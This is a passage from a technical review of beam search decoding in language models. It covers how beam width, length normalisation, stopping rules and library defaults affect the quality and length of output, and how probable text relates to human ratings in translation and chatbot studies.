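Copies made up 2.6% of the French translations with greedy decoding and 3.5% with 20 beams. To test the effect of copies in training data, the researchers started with data that had none and replaced randomly chosen translations with copies. Replacing just 1% lowered the BLEU score with 20 beams by 3.3 points. Replacing 10% cut the score by more than half at every width except greedy decoding. When they trained on the clean data alone, wider beams improved the score. So whether a wide beam does harm depends partly on the training data.

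Copies explain only part of the decline. Cohen found that, at 25 beams, copies made up about 40% of the German translations that had an unlikely first token and scored worse than the greedy version. The Chinese translations contained no copies, but their scores still fell. By analogy, we can conjecture that a chat-tuned model might have similar sequences, such as a stock apology that is an unlikely way to begin a particular reply but becomes highly predictable after its first few words.

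### Beam search and evenly spread information

Meister and colleagues approached the problem from the other side and asked why narrow beams work so well. They added a penalty to the usual objective, so that the best text is the one that maximises

log p(y | x) − λ Σ_t d_t²

Here d_t is the search discrepancy and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is zero, the best text is the mode. As λ grows without limit, the penalty rules out any discrepancy, and the best text is the greedy one. For wider beams, the researchers proved a similar result about the whole set of k texts. Beam search is therefore an exact solution to this penalized problem, although it is usually seen as an imperfect way to find the mode.

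An unlimited penalty on every departure from the locally best choice leaves only that choice, so the proof explains little about quality. The effect of a moderate penalty is more informative. Because the discrepancies are squared, a single discrepancy of 3 adds as much to the penalty as nine of 1. The penalty therefore falls most heavily on texts with one very unlikely token, the pattern Cohen and Beck associated with poor scores.

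Meister and colleagues connect this to uniform information density, a hypothesis from the study of human language. According to this hypothesis, speakers choosing between ways to say the same thing prefer the one that spreads information more evenly. Their example is "How big is the family that you cook for?" The word "that" is optional, but without it, "you" both marks the start of a new clause and supplies its first word.

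The standard deviation of a text's surprisals measures how uneven they are. It is 0.11 for "Good, thanks" and 0.95 for "Splendid, thanks", which has nearly all of its surprisal in the first token. Meister and colleagues ran exact searches with different values of λ on translation models and plotted the results alongside those from beams of 5 and 100. Translations with a larger spread of surprisals had clearly lower BLEU scores. A stronger penalty brought the quality of exact search close to that of a well-chosen beam.

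They also applied such penalties within beam search. On 1,000 sentences translated from English to French, ordinary beam search scored 36.42 with 5 beams, 36.30 with 10, 32.83 with 100 and 14.66 with 500. With the most effective penalty, it still scored 36.35 with 500 beams.

These results support a link between large discrepancies and poor translations, but they are weaker evidence that unevenness explains the link. The two penalties that measured evenness most directly, one using the variance of the surprisals and the other the differences in surprisal between neighbouring tokens, worked less well than penalties that also discouraged high surprisal. Avoiding very unlikely tokens may therefore matter more than spreading information evenly.

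The researchers suggest that beam search succeeds partly because it favours text that people prefer. But their experiments measured how closely the output resembled human translations, and nobody rated the results. The hypothesis also concerns different ways of saying the same thing. Two translations of a sentence say nearly the same thing, but two replies to a question about someone's weekend may have nothing in common.

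### Unlikely tokens and rare words

A token can be unlikely in its context without being rare in the language. "The" is one of the most common words in English but a very unlikely start to a French translation. "Photosynthesis" is much rarer, yet it is likely after "Plants make sugar by". Surprisal measures how unlikely a token is in its context, while a word's frequency in ordinary text shows how rare it is in the language.

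The Llama 3 researchers' conjecture that wide beams bring in obscure words conflates words that are rare in general with words that are unlikely in context. The translation and summarisation results support only the claim that wide beams bring in words that are unlikely in context. A day of the week and the first word of a copied English sentence may both be familiar words, though the model gave them a low probability at that point.

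Ott and colleagues also found that, across 300,000 sentences, beam search with five beams used common words more often than the human translations did, and rarer words less often. This is the opposite of what the conjecture would suggest. Sampling came close to the human frequencies except for extremely rare words. Only 20% of the tokens chosen by beam search had a probability below 0.7.

In another experiment, they replaced each of ten words in the training data with one of two substitutes, in varying proportions. Sampling reproduced the proportions closely, but beam search overused the more common substitute. If a model has learned that people answer "good" 60% of the time and "fine" 40% of the time, beam search will tend to produce "good" far more than 60% of the time.

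The comparison only covered beam search and sampling, so it doesn't show how word frequency changes from two beams to eight. It does make it unlikely that wider beams generally lead to more obscure words. A wide beam is more likely to produce an odd opening followed by bland, predictable text. Readers might notice the opening and think the vocabulary is unusual, even if the whole reply uses fewer rare words than a person would.

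### Do chat-tuned models behave the same way?

The systems in these experiments date from before 2021 and weren't chatbots. Cohen and Beck tested recurrent and convolutional networks, and Cohen left testing the Transformer, the design behind current chat models, for future work. At least one of the translation models that Meister and colleagues tested was a Transformer, and its scores also fell with wide beams, so the problem isn't limited to older designs.

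No published study seems to have measured token surprisals or search discrepancies in a chat-tuned model's replies at different beam widths. Recent work on beam search in large language models has looked at complete answers. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) uses the probability of each answer in the beam to estimate the model's uncertainty. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) tested three 7-billion-parameter models on 5,975 questions and found that searches guided by perplexity did not benefit from any wider beam it tried. That result concerns reasoning quality and could have causes other than unlikely tokens.

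The best available clue comes from *LLM Probability Concentration*, in which Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured how many plausible next tokens a model has. Their measure, the branching factor, is the exponential of the average entropy per token, so a value of 4 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. They drew 50 samples for each prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, with and without chat tuning. Chat tuning reduced the branching factor two- to fivefold overall, and sometimes much more at the start of a reply, for example from 12 to 1.2.

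This should make beam search less likely to choose a reply with an unlikely opening. If a chat-tuned model gives its most likely opening token a probability of 0.95, any other opening token has a discrepancy of at least 2.9. A branching factor of 1.2 corresponds to an average surprisal of about 0.18 per token, or 3.6 over a reply of 20 tokens. To score higher than that reply, one with a different opening would need to be almost certain from its second token to its last. Small beams should therefore often return the greedy reply, or something close to it, when replies are short. A reply of several hundred tokens has far more total surprisal, so with a wide beam, a more predictable continuation could still make up for an odd opening.

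Yang and colleagues argue that the choice of decoding method affects chat-tuned models less because they have fewer plausible continuations. The Llama 3 results are loosely consistent with this, since the Instruct model's scores changed little with beam width except on the negotiation measure, but doubts about that study's baseline make them weak support.

Wider beams may put unlikely words into a base model's replies more often than into a chat model's. Yang and colleagues found that giving a base model a short opening in the style of an assistant made the rest of its text much more predictable. They suggest that words such as "Sure" lead into predictable text that the base model had already learned, and that chat tuning mainly steers the model towards such openings. In a casual conversation, "Sure" might be an unlikely start for a base model but lead to very probable text, and a wide beam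 can find that kind of branch. If so, wider beams would make a base model sound more like an assistant and less like a friend texting. Nobody appears to have tested this, but a simple first step would be to record the discrepancy at each position of the replies for every beam width.

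## Do wider beams make replies longer or shorter?

Wider beams can make replies longer or shorter. When a program ranks texts by their raw log-probability, wider beams tend to produce shorter texts, and an exhaustive search often returns an empty one. Dividing the score by length, which common software does by default, removes most of this effect in translation but can favour long, repetitive text elsewhere. The rule that ends the search also affects length. Furniturewala and colleagues' suggestion that extra beams bring longer texts could be true under some settings, but it isn't true of beam search in general.

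### Short replies under the raw score

Adding a token can't raise a reply's raw score, so a long reply has to be very predictable to outscore a short one. If a model gives each token of a good 20-token reply a probability of 0.7, the whole reply has a probability of about 0.0008. An empty reply is more probable than that if the end-of-sequence token has a probability of 0.001 as the first token, even though sampling would produce an empty reply only about once in a thousand attempts.

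A narrow beam usually misses the empty reply, because a token with a probability of 0.001 is seldom among the k most probable first tokens. A wider beam is more likely to keep it. Its score then stays the same while every other score falls with each new token, so the empty reply may end up with the highest score. Replies that break off after a few words can outscore longer ones in the same way.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, measured how far this goes by finding the mode exactly. Their program follows one text at a time and abandons it once its log-probability falls below that of the best complete text found so far. Further tokens can only lower the log-probability, so the program never discards the mode. They applied it to a Transformer that translated 2,169 English sentences into German.

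| Search | BLEU | Length relative to human translations | Sentences where the search missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| 10 beams | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

The most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences, and for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. Beam search didn't shorten translations nearly this much, and even with 100 beams it missed the most probable translation for 53.6% of the sentences. By that width, though, its translations were already too short and the BLEU score had dropped. In three other translation models, the most probable translation was empty for 26% to 48% of the sentences.

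Even when the researchers ruled out empty translations by requiring each one to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, a cluster of the most probable translations was only 30% to 50% as long as the source.

Open-ended text follows the same trend. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens. The average length of the continuations fell linearly as the beam widened. The number of distinct three-word sequences was far below that in human text but stayed constant across beam widths, which suggests that much of the missing text was repetition. With 64 or more beams, two sizes of GPT-2 stopped immediately after a prompt about a herd of unicorns.

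Chat tuning makes a model's most probable reply less likely to be empty. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) used exact search to find the most probable replies to 1,000 instructions. They tested LLaMA-7B, an early base model from Meta, and Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions that other developers had tuned to follow instructions. The most probable reply was empty for 70.7% of the instructions with LLaMA-7B, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. For another 46 instructions, Alpaca's most probable reply was a placeholder meaning "no output". The researchers find the improvement unsurprising, because the tuning data always contained full replies.

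The instructions for which the tuned models' most likely reply was still empty were mostly open-ended questions. Yoshida and colleagues think this happens because probability is spread over many good texts, which also lets copied sentences outscore good translations in machine translation. They imagine a scientific paper with 2^100 equally good abstracts and a training set in which ten bad texts occasionally take an abstract's place. Even a perfectly trained model's most likely output would be a bad text unless the bad texts made up less than about 8 in 10^30 of the examples.

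"How was your weekend?" is an open-ended question too, so its most probable reply could well be very short. But these results are for exact search, and a search with a beam width of two to eight would probably find such replies much less often.

### Adjusting the score for length

The usual remedy is length normalisation. If |y| is the number of tokens in the reply, the adjusted score is

score(y) = log p(y | x) / |y|^α

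With α = 0, the score is the raw log-probability, and with α = 1, it is the average log-probability per token. The scores are negative, so dividing by a larger number brings a long text's score closer to zero and improves its rank.

The translation system that Google described in 2016 uses a gentler version, which adds a constant to the length:

score(y) = log p(y | x) / [(5 + |y|)^α / (5 + 1)^α]

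A third method adds a fixed reward γ for every token:

score(y) = log p(y | x) + γ|y|

The scoring formula can determine which reply beam search returns. Suppose the search has finished two replies, one of 5 tokens with a log-probability of −4 and one of 40 tokens with a log-probability of −20.

| Score | 5-token reply | 40-token reply | Reply returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum (α = 0) | −4.00 | −20.00 | Short |
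| Division by length, α = 0.6 | −1.52 | −2.19 | Short |
| Division by length, α = 1 | −0.80 | −0.50 | Long |
| Google's version, α = 1 | −2.40 | −2.67 | Short |
| Reward of 0.5 per token | −1.50 | 0.00 | Long |

With simple division, the long reply scores higher once α exceeds about 0.77. With Google's version, α has to exceed about 1.07, because adding 5 to both lengths brings their ratio closer to 1. With a reward per token, the long reply scores higher once γ exceeds about 0.46.

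Dividing by length also removes the advantage of the empty reply in the earlier example. If the end-of-sequence token counts towards the length, the empty reply, with a probability of 0.001, has an average log-probability of −6.9. The good reply, with a probability of 0.7 per token, has an average of −0.36.

Stahlberg and Byrne used about half of their sentences to test dividing each translation's score by its length. Without this normalisation, the translations were 1.00 times as long as the human ones with 10 beams, 0.98 times with 30 and 0.74 times with exact search. With it, the ratios were 1.03, 1.04 and 1.03, so a wider search hardly affected length. Normalisation raised the BLEU score for exact search from 27.2 to 36.4, still slightly below the 37.0 for 10 beams without it.

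This is good evidence that the score, rather than beam width alone, causes the shortening in translation. But Stahlberg and Byrne warn that adjustments to the score often work for only one beam size unless developers retune them. The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) adds that normalisation doesn't fully prevent the decline in quality at the largest widths. Translation also suits these adjustments, because the source sentence largely determines how long a good translation should be, while a question about someone's weekend leaves the length of the answer open.

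### Repetition loops

In open-ended text, a high average log-probability may just mean that the text repeats itself. Holtzman and colleagues found that each time a phrase is repeated, GPT-2 gives the next repetition a higher probability. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tested, whatever their length, and even for phrases sampled at random.

The following invented example shows how this affects the score. A 10-token sentence has a log-probability of −10. The second copy adds −3, the third −1 and the fourth −0.5. For simplicity, the table leaves out the end-of-sequence token.

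| Copies of the sentence | Tokens | Raw sum | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −10.0 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | −13.0 | −0.65 |
| 3 | 30 | −14.0 | −0.47 |
| 4 | 40 | −14.5 | −0.36 |

Each extra copy of the repeated text lowers the total log-probability but raises the average per token. Any continuation raises the average if its tokens are more probable than the text's average so far, and a loop keeps supplying such tokens. Length normalisation can therefore replace a bias towards short replies with a bias towards long, repetitive ones.

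In the GPT-2 experiment, text generated with 16 beams had a perplexity of 1.48, compared with 12.38 for human text. The average log-probabilities per token are therefore about −0.39 and −2.52, so a score based on this average would rank typical beam search text far above typical human text.

Holtzman and colleagues counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with a phrase of at least two tokens that appeared three or more times in a row. By this test, 73.7% of greedy continuations were repetitive, compared with 28.9% for 16 beams and 0.3% for human text. They attribute most of the improvement from extra beams to the shorter texts. Even with 32 beams, GPT-2 continued the unicorn prompt by naming the same Mexican university over and over.

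GPT-2 had no chat tuning, so these rates probably overstate how often a current chat model would loop. But the arithmetic applies to any model in which repetition becomes more probable the longer it continues.

### When the search stops

Normalisation can favour a long reply only if the search continues until that reply is complete. Many programs stop earlier, as soon as they have k finished texts. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2024) call this rule "first come, first served" in *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search*.

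Under this rule, the beam width controls both how many partial texts the search keeps and how long it runs. With two beams, the search ends as soon as it has two finished texts. In the earlier example of replies of 5 and 40 tokens, the average per token favours the long reply. But if a second short reply finishes at the sixth token, the program returns one of the two short replies before the long one is finished.

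With eight beams, the search continues until it has eight finished texts, which gives long replies more time to finish. But a wider beam also accepts less probable endings, so finished texts may accumulate faster. Whether replies get longer or shorter overall depends on the model and the prompt.

Kasai and colleagues separate the two roles of k by changing one line of the program. The search stops when it has k × p finished texts, where p is a "patience factor". With p = 1, nothing changes. The search stops after ten finished texts with five beams and p = 2, and after two with four beams and p = 0.5.

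They tested the change on translation in eight directions with p = 2, and on summarising two collections of news articles with p = 0.5. They scored translations with COMET, an automatic quality measure, and summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words shared with a human summary. They also tested the older version of beam search, in which finished texts stay in the beam and the search ends only when all k texts in it are complete. The table shows part of their results.

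| Method | English to Polish (COMET) | CNN/Daily Mail summaries (ROUGE-L) | XSum summaries (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 46.0 | 30.7 | 34.3 |
| Finished texts stay in the beam | 52.7 | 28.0 | 33.1 |
| First come, first served | 52.1 | 30.3 | 34.4 |
| First come, first served, with patience factor | 53.0 | 31.2 | 35.4 |

The patience factor improved on the ordinary first-come-first-served rule by 0.1 to 0.9 points in all eight translation directions and by about one point on both sets of summaries, with negligible slowdown. Translation benefited from a longer search and summarisation from a shorter one. The researchers suggest this may be because summaries should be concise. That would make sense if stopping early keeps texts short, but these scores measure quality rather than length.

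The older version did worse than greedy decoding on both sets of summaries, although it used the same models and beam widths as the other two versions of beam search. Reporting only the number of beams therefore leaves out which version was used, and this can matter as much as the width.

### Default settings

If someone changes only the number of beams, the program's other settings stay at their defaults. The table shows these defaults for two widely used programs. Transformers is the Hugging Face library, and its version 4 settings appear in Hugging Face's *Generation*. Developers use vLLM to run language models efficiently.

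| Setting | Transformers, version 4 | vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Number of beams | 1 | None, the user must choose |
| Exponent α | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Early stopping | False | No such setting |
| Maximum length | 20 tokens, including the prompt | None, the user must choose |

So both programs rank finished texts by their average log-probability per token unless the user changes α. The α setting is named `length_penalty`, which is confusing because higher values favour longer texts. A user who wants the raw sum has to set it to 0.

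The early stopping setting in Transformers has three options. "True" ends the search as soon as there are as many finished texts as beams, which is the first-come-first-served rule. "False", the default, ends it when a better text seems very unlikely. "Never" continues until no better text is possible. With the raw sum, an unfinished text's score can only fall, so it is easy to tell when no better text is possible. With the average per token, the score can still rise, so the default relies on a rule of thumb and may miss a long text that would have scored highest.

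Hugging Face's documentation for a release candidate of version 5 describes the same options but no longer lists their default values. A copy of newer source code with Hugging Face's copyright notice still uses 1.0 and "False" when the user leaves these options blank.

The same α can also have different effects in different releases, depending on which tokens the program counts. The current version of vLLM counts only the reply's tokens, including the end-of-sequence token, but an older release also counted the prompt. Transformers once had a similar problem, which the code change *Fix beam score calculation issue for decoder-only models* corrected by subtracting the prompt's length.

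Counting the prompt nearly cancels the normalisation. After a 1,000-token prompt, the program would divide the score of the 5-token reply by 1,005 and that of the 40-token reply by 1,040. The results are −0.004 and −0.019, so the short reply scores higher, as it does under the raw sum. In this example, a four-token prompt is enough to reverse the choice. In a chat, the prompt usually includes the earlier turns, so the bias towards short replies would grow as the conversation went on.

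### Chat replies with two to eight beams

Empty replies should be rare at the widths in the Llama 3 study. With eight beams, a reply could be empty only if the end-of-sequence token were among the model's eight most probable first tokens, which is unlikely in a model that has learned to answer every message. Replies that end a sentence or two early are more likely, because the end-of-sequence token is often plausible after a complete sentence.

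Whether extra beams favour these shorter replies depends largely on α. With α = 0, a reply that stops after its first sentence outscores the same reply with a second sentence, unless the model assigns a very low probability to ending there. With α = 1, adding the second sentence raises the score whenever it is more predictable than the first. Polite closing phrases and offers of further help may well be that predictable, so wider beams could make a chat model's replies longer under the default settings.

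This remains a conjecture, since researchers don't appear to have measured reply length against beam width in a recent chat-tuned model. Furniturewala and colleagues don't report their α or stopping rule, and their verbosity measure doesn't distinguish replies that are too long from those that are too short. Someone could test the conjecture by generating replies at each width with α = 0 and α = 1, keeping the stopping rule fixed, and counting the tokens.

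Such a test would also help interpret scores for human-likeness. The text messages in the Llama 3 study were short, while preference training tends to make models write longer replies. If a model's replies are already too long, a beam setting that shortens them could make them look more human without improving their content.

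## Do people prefer the replies a model finds most probable?

People tend to prefer more probable text up to a point, after which their ratings fall. That point varies with the task and the prompt. In the chatbots of 2018 to 2022, beam search did about as well as greedy decoding or somewhat better, and the few experiments that compared wider beams were too small to show which width people liked best. One defence of probable text is that a few broken outputs rank highest but the text just below them is good. The evidence supports this for short translations and stories, but hardly anyone has tested it on chat replies.

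### Ratings of equally long texts

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, compared human ratings with log-probability. They gave GPT-2 the first 20 words of a news article and had it write exactly 30 more tokens, so differences in length can't explain their result. They picked 100 continuations covering a wide range of log-probabilities, and 146 crowdworkers rated them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

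Ratings rose with log-probability up to −58.09 and fell above it. This turning point is about −1.94 per token, or a typical token probability of 0.14. The data are too sparse to locate it to two decimal places, since the published curve has only about 20 points, each an average over five texts.

A sensible continuation of a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team, had a log-probability of −74. A more probable continuation, at −14, started well but then copied the prompt. A continuation of a different prompt had a much lower log-probability, −229, and was nonsense.

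Beam search with GPT-2 probably produces text whose log probability is well above the turning point. In the experiment by Holtzman and colleagues, text generated with 16 beams had an average log probability of −0.39 per token, compared with −2.52 for human text. Over 30 tokens, that would total about −12 for beam search and −76 for human text. The comparison is rough because the texts in the experiment were longer and had more room to become repetitive.

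Zhang and colleagues then used the curve to build a sampling method that favoured probable texts but rejected any with a log probability above −58.09. Raters scored it below every other method in the study. One likely reason is that the same limit doesn't suit every prompt. For one prompt, fewer than 0.5% of GPT-2's samples were above the limit, but for others it could exclude nearly half.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues paired texts with the same total log-probability, one sampled directly from the model and the other at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens at every step. Raters clearly preferred the texts sampled at 0.7. How surprisal is distributed over a text's tokens may therefore matter as well as the total, as it seemed to in translation.

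### The expected information hypothesis

If the best log-probability differs from prompt to prompt, the model's entropy for each prompt may determine it. In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) hypothesized that text seems human when the information it contains, I(y), is close to this entropy, H. They measure I(y) by the text's total surprisal, and H is the average of I(y) over texts sampled from the model for that prompt. Text with much more information than H is hard to follow, and text with much less is dull.

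A language model's most probable text can be unusual, just as the most probable sequence of flips from a biased coin can be. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, with a log-probability of −51.1. Any particular sequence with 60 heads has a log-probability of −67.3, which makes it about 11 million times less probable. But there are around 10^28 such sequences and only one with 100 heads, so nobody would expect to see 100 heads.

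The researchers tested the hypothesis on news summaries and on stories written by a version of GPT-2 trained for the purpose. They used eight decoding methods, including greedy decoding and beam search with 5 and 10 beams. For each task and method, five people rated 200 texts. They drew 100 samples for every prompt to estimate the entropy.

For the stories, the human-written text and the three best-rated machine texts fell within one standard deviation of the entropy significantly more often than random samples from the model did. Texts inside this range also had significantly higher average ratings than texts outside it. The paper reports no correlation coefficients, so it is hard to say how closely ratings follow distance from the entropy.

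This result calls for caution for three reasons. Fewer than 5% of the texts had more information than the range allows, so the test mostly compares typical texts with very probable ones. Many of the very probable stories were also broken. Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*, used the same kind of story model with the same beam widths, and 88% to 98% of its greedy and beam search stories ended in a loop. Raters may have been reacting to the loops rather than to a lack of information. The raters also scored the stories for fluency and naturalness, and naturalness is closer to human-likeness than to preference.

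### Different tasks, different results

Wiher and colleagues also collected ratings for chat replies and news summaries, where fewer than 1% of the texts fell into loops. The replies came from DialoGPT, a model related to GPT-2 and trained on online conversations. For each method, five people rated each of 200 texts on an eight-point scale. They judged how natural the chat replies were and how well they fitted the conversation, and they judged summaries by quality and accuracy. The table shows the average ratings for most of the methods. Diverse beam search divides the beams into groups and penalises a group for choosing the same tokens as other groups.

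| Method | Chat replies | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 4.66 | 3.67 |
| 5 beams | 4.50 | 5.24 |
| 10 beams | 4.46 | 5.18 |
| Diverse beam search | 4.69 | 5.12 |
| Top-k sampling from 30 tokens | 4.23 | 4.28 |
| Nucleus sampling at 0.85 | 3.91 | 3.98 |
| Sampling from the full vocabulary | 3.33 | 1.83 |

On both tasks, raters scored beam search above every kind of sampling and above the human-written texts. The order was reversed for stories, where the best greedy or beam search output nearly always ranked below the worst sampled one.

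Wiher and colleagues conclude that probable text does better when the input more closely determines the output. A news article largely determines its summary, while a story prompt leaves almost everything open. Chat replies didn't fit this pattern neatly, because people rated the probable replies highly, but the replies' variety was more like that of open-ended text.

Going from greedy decoding to 5 beams raised the rating of summaries by 1.56 points and lowered that of chat replies by 0.17. The drop for chat is too small to mean much, since even the best method, diverse beam search, was not significantly better than greedy decoding or either beam width. In this experiment, the choice between search and sampling made a large difference to chat ratings, but beam width made little.

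These raters judged single replies. A reply such as "I don't know" may be fine once but tiresome the fifth time, so ratings of whole conversations better measure how well a chatbot's replies suit people.

### Persona-based chat, 2018 and 2019

In *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling*, Kulikov, Miller and colleagues (2018) had people chat live with a small recurrent network trained on Persona-Chat. In that collection of conversations, each speaker plays a character described in a few lines, such as "I have two dogs". After at least five turns, the person rated the conversation from 1 to 4. The researchers used a statistical model to correct for some people rating more generously than others.

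In *Multi-Turn Beam Search for Neural Dialogue Modeling*, Kulikov, Lee and Cho (2019) compared wider beams using much the same set-up, with ratings from 0 to 3. Each score in the table comes from about 50 conversations and is shown with its standard deviation.

| Experiment | Who or what wrote the replies | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, scale of 1 to 4 | Greedy decoding | 2.30 ± 0.24 |
| | 5 beams | 2.70 ± 0.27 |
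| | Iterative beam search | 2.67 ± 0.23 |
| | A person | 3.37 ± 0.22 |
| 2019, scale of 0 to 3 | 10 beams | 1.67 ± 0.16 |
| | 20 beams | 1.50 ± 0.18 |
| | 100 beams | 1.45 ± 0.18 |
| | 10 beams, looking four turns ahead | 1.98 ± 0.19 |
| | A person | 2.66 ± 0.22 |

In a 2018 study by Kulikov, Miller and colleagues, beam search with five beams did better than greedy decoding. Its overall score was 0.40 higher, only slightly more than the uncertainty in that difference, which is about 0.36 if the errors in the two scores are independent. Raters also marked individual exchanges as good or bad, and the corrected share of bad ones fell from 54% to 27%. The researchers attribute the improvement entirely to the search method. But their beam search also used a length adjustment and a rule against repeating phrases, and the greedy version seems to have had no such rule. In one greedy conversation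 they published, the model replied, "I love hiking, I love hiking, I love hiking." Some of the gain may therefore come from the ban on repetition.

Iterative beam search runs several beam searches at once and makes each avoid replies similar to those the others have found. It raised the average log-probability of a reply from −7.26 to −5.95, but raters scored its replies no higher than those from ordinary beam search. Replies written by people averaged −42.95 under the same model and received by far the best ratings. Length may account for part of the gap in log-probability, because these figures are totals for whole replies.

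Kulikov, Miller and colleagues chose five beams because smaller beams had worked better in their preliminary tests, but they give no figures for those tests. The 2019 scores also fall as the beam widens, but the drop of 0.22 from 10 to 100 beams is smaller than its uncertainty of about 0.24. Kulikov, Lee and Cho observed that the top candidates in a large beam were often short and generic. This evidence is at most a hint that very wide beams harm conversation. Neither experiment tested two, four, six or eight beams.

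The method that looks ahead uses ordinary beam search to find several candidate replies, predicts how the conversation might continue after each one, and picks the reply that leads to the most probable conversation. This may not be the reply that is most probable on its own. In one example, a person asked whether the model liked radio programmes. The most probable reply did not answer the question but asked what kind of music the person liked. With one turn of look-ahead, the method chose a reply that said yes and mentioned dancing.

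Conversations with 100 beams had an average negative log-likelihood of 3.37 and a rating of 1.45. Those with 10 beams and one turn of lookahead were almost equally probable, at 3.36, but were rated 1.80. That difference isn't conclusive either, but it suggests that the search method can matter more than the probability of the replies it finds.

### Beam size and reply length in Facebook's 2020 chatbot

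*Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Facebook, 2020) tested beam width on a much larger model, with 2.7 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on Reddit discussions and then on smaller collections of conversations that showed personality, empathy and knowledge. To save time, they had each version of the chatbot talk to itself. People then read two of these conversations side by side and chose which speaker they would prefer to talk to for a long conversation. Each comparison had about 140 judgements.

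| Version | Compared with | Judgements in favour of the version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 beams | 1 beam | 55% |
| 10 beams | 30 beams | 58% |
| 10 beams | Top-k sampling from 40 tokens | 50% |
| 10 beams | Sampling 20 replies and ranking them | 48% |
| At least 5 tokens per reply | No minimum length | 52% |
| At least 10 tokens per reply | No minimum length | 68% |
| At least 20 tokens per reply | No minimum length | 83% |
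| At least 40 tokens per reply | No minimum length | 82% |

The researchers saw a "sweet spot" at 10 beams, but none of the first four results is statistically significant. With 140 judgements, a split has to reach about 60 to 40 to be unlikely by chance. These results are compatible with a peak somewhere between 1 and 30 beams, but also with width having no effect.

Setting a minimum reply length had a far larger effect. Without a minimum, beam search produced replies of 9.5 tokens on average, while people talking to each other averaged 18.0. With a minimum of 20 tokens, the average was 21.3, so the search often stopped almost as soon as it reached the minimum.

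The difference also appeared in conversations with real people. Judges compared these with conversations between two people and preferred the chatbot in 49% of cases when it had a minimum reply length and in 21% when it didn't. Both versions used the same model, but the minimum length ruled out the short replies that the search would otherwise have chosen. Researchers who change beam width without controlling reply length could easily mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

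The judges also compared the chatbot with Meena, a chatbot from Google, choosing which they would rather talk to and, separately, which sounded more human. The standard version won 75% of comparisons on preference and 65% on sounding human. Another version, trained to avoid overused phrases, won 64% and 70%. Less formulaic wording may have made the chatbot seem more human without making people want to talk to it more.

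The researchers' explanation is that their beam search overused phrases such as "do you like" and "lot of fun", but the repetition was hard to notice because the conversations were short and judges saw them separately. Someone who used the chatbot every day might well find the repetition more annoying. All the ratings described so far have this limitation, which probably makes the scores for beam search too high.

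### Ratings of chat-tuned models since 2024

The models in these experiments were trained mainly to predict text, and none had the preference training that is now usual. No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have asked people to rate a chat-tuned model's replies at several beam widths, perhaps partly because few developers use beam search. *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization* (2024) describes it as typically not used when language models follow instructions. The closest comparison of widths, in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (Wu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), relies mainly on a language model to judge the replies.

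The closest human test is in *Creative Beam Search* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2024), which used diverse beam search to produce four candidate replies from the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, then had the same model select the most creative. Thirty-one computer science students entered their own creative requests and compared the model's selection with a reply from nucleus sampling. They preferred the model's selection in 45% of 217 comparisons and the nucleus sampling reply in 29%, and found the two too similar to choose between in the other 26%.

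This result is weak evidence about ordinary beam search, because the model could override the search's ranking. It did so in 71% of cases, and in these the students favoured the new method in 34% of all answers and sampling in 18%. In the other 29%, the model picked the search's top-ranked candidate, and the students were evenly split, with 11% of all answers favouring each method. This group has only about 60 answers, and the students were judging creativity rather than overall quality. Still, the new method had an advantage over sampling only when the model departed from the search's first choice.

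### Good text beneath a bad mode

Yoshida and colleagues object to the conclusion that probable text is bad text. As their example of the scientific abstracts illustrated, a few broken outputs can outrank many good ones even in a perfectly trained model. A simple formula gives the share of broken outputs at which this happens.

Suppose there are N good replies to a prompt, all equally likely, and that M bad ones replace them in a fraction ε of the training examples. Each good reply then has a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad one a probability of ε/M. A bad reply is the mode whenever

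ε > M / (M + N)

If a short sentence has 20 good translations and 10 bad outputs, errors would have to make up more than a third of the data for a bad output to be the most probable. When there are more good replies, a much smaller share of errors is enough.

Other kinds of error harm sampled outputs but not the most probable one. Yoshida and colleagues imagine 100-word stories in which each word has a 10% chance of being misspelled. A model that learned this distribution perfectly would misspell about ten words in a typical sample, and only about one sample in 38,000 would have no errors. Its most probable story would have none, because the correct spelling of each word is more likely than any particular misspelling. Top-k and nucleus sampling reduce these errors by removing unlikely tokens. The researchers argue that search needs a comparable safeguard against broken outputs.

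In one translation model, the probability of an empty output fell as the source sentence got longer, yet the empty output was more often the most probable one. This could happen if longer sentences have many more good translations, so that the probability of each one falls even faster than that of the empty output.

To find the most probable outputs that weren't empty, the researchers searched for the most probable text of a given length, up to 12 tokens. They did this for the translation model and for a GPT-2 model trained on short stories. The table shows some of the results for a Chinese headline about bombs in Thailand.

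| Length required | Most probable translation | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | (empty) | −7.91 |
| 4 tokens | "Four people died" | −9.22 |
| 8 tokens | "In Thailand, four people died." | −10.37 |
| 12 tokens | "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." | −9.60 |

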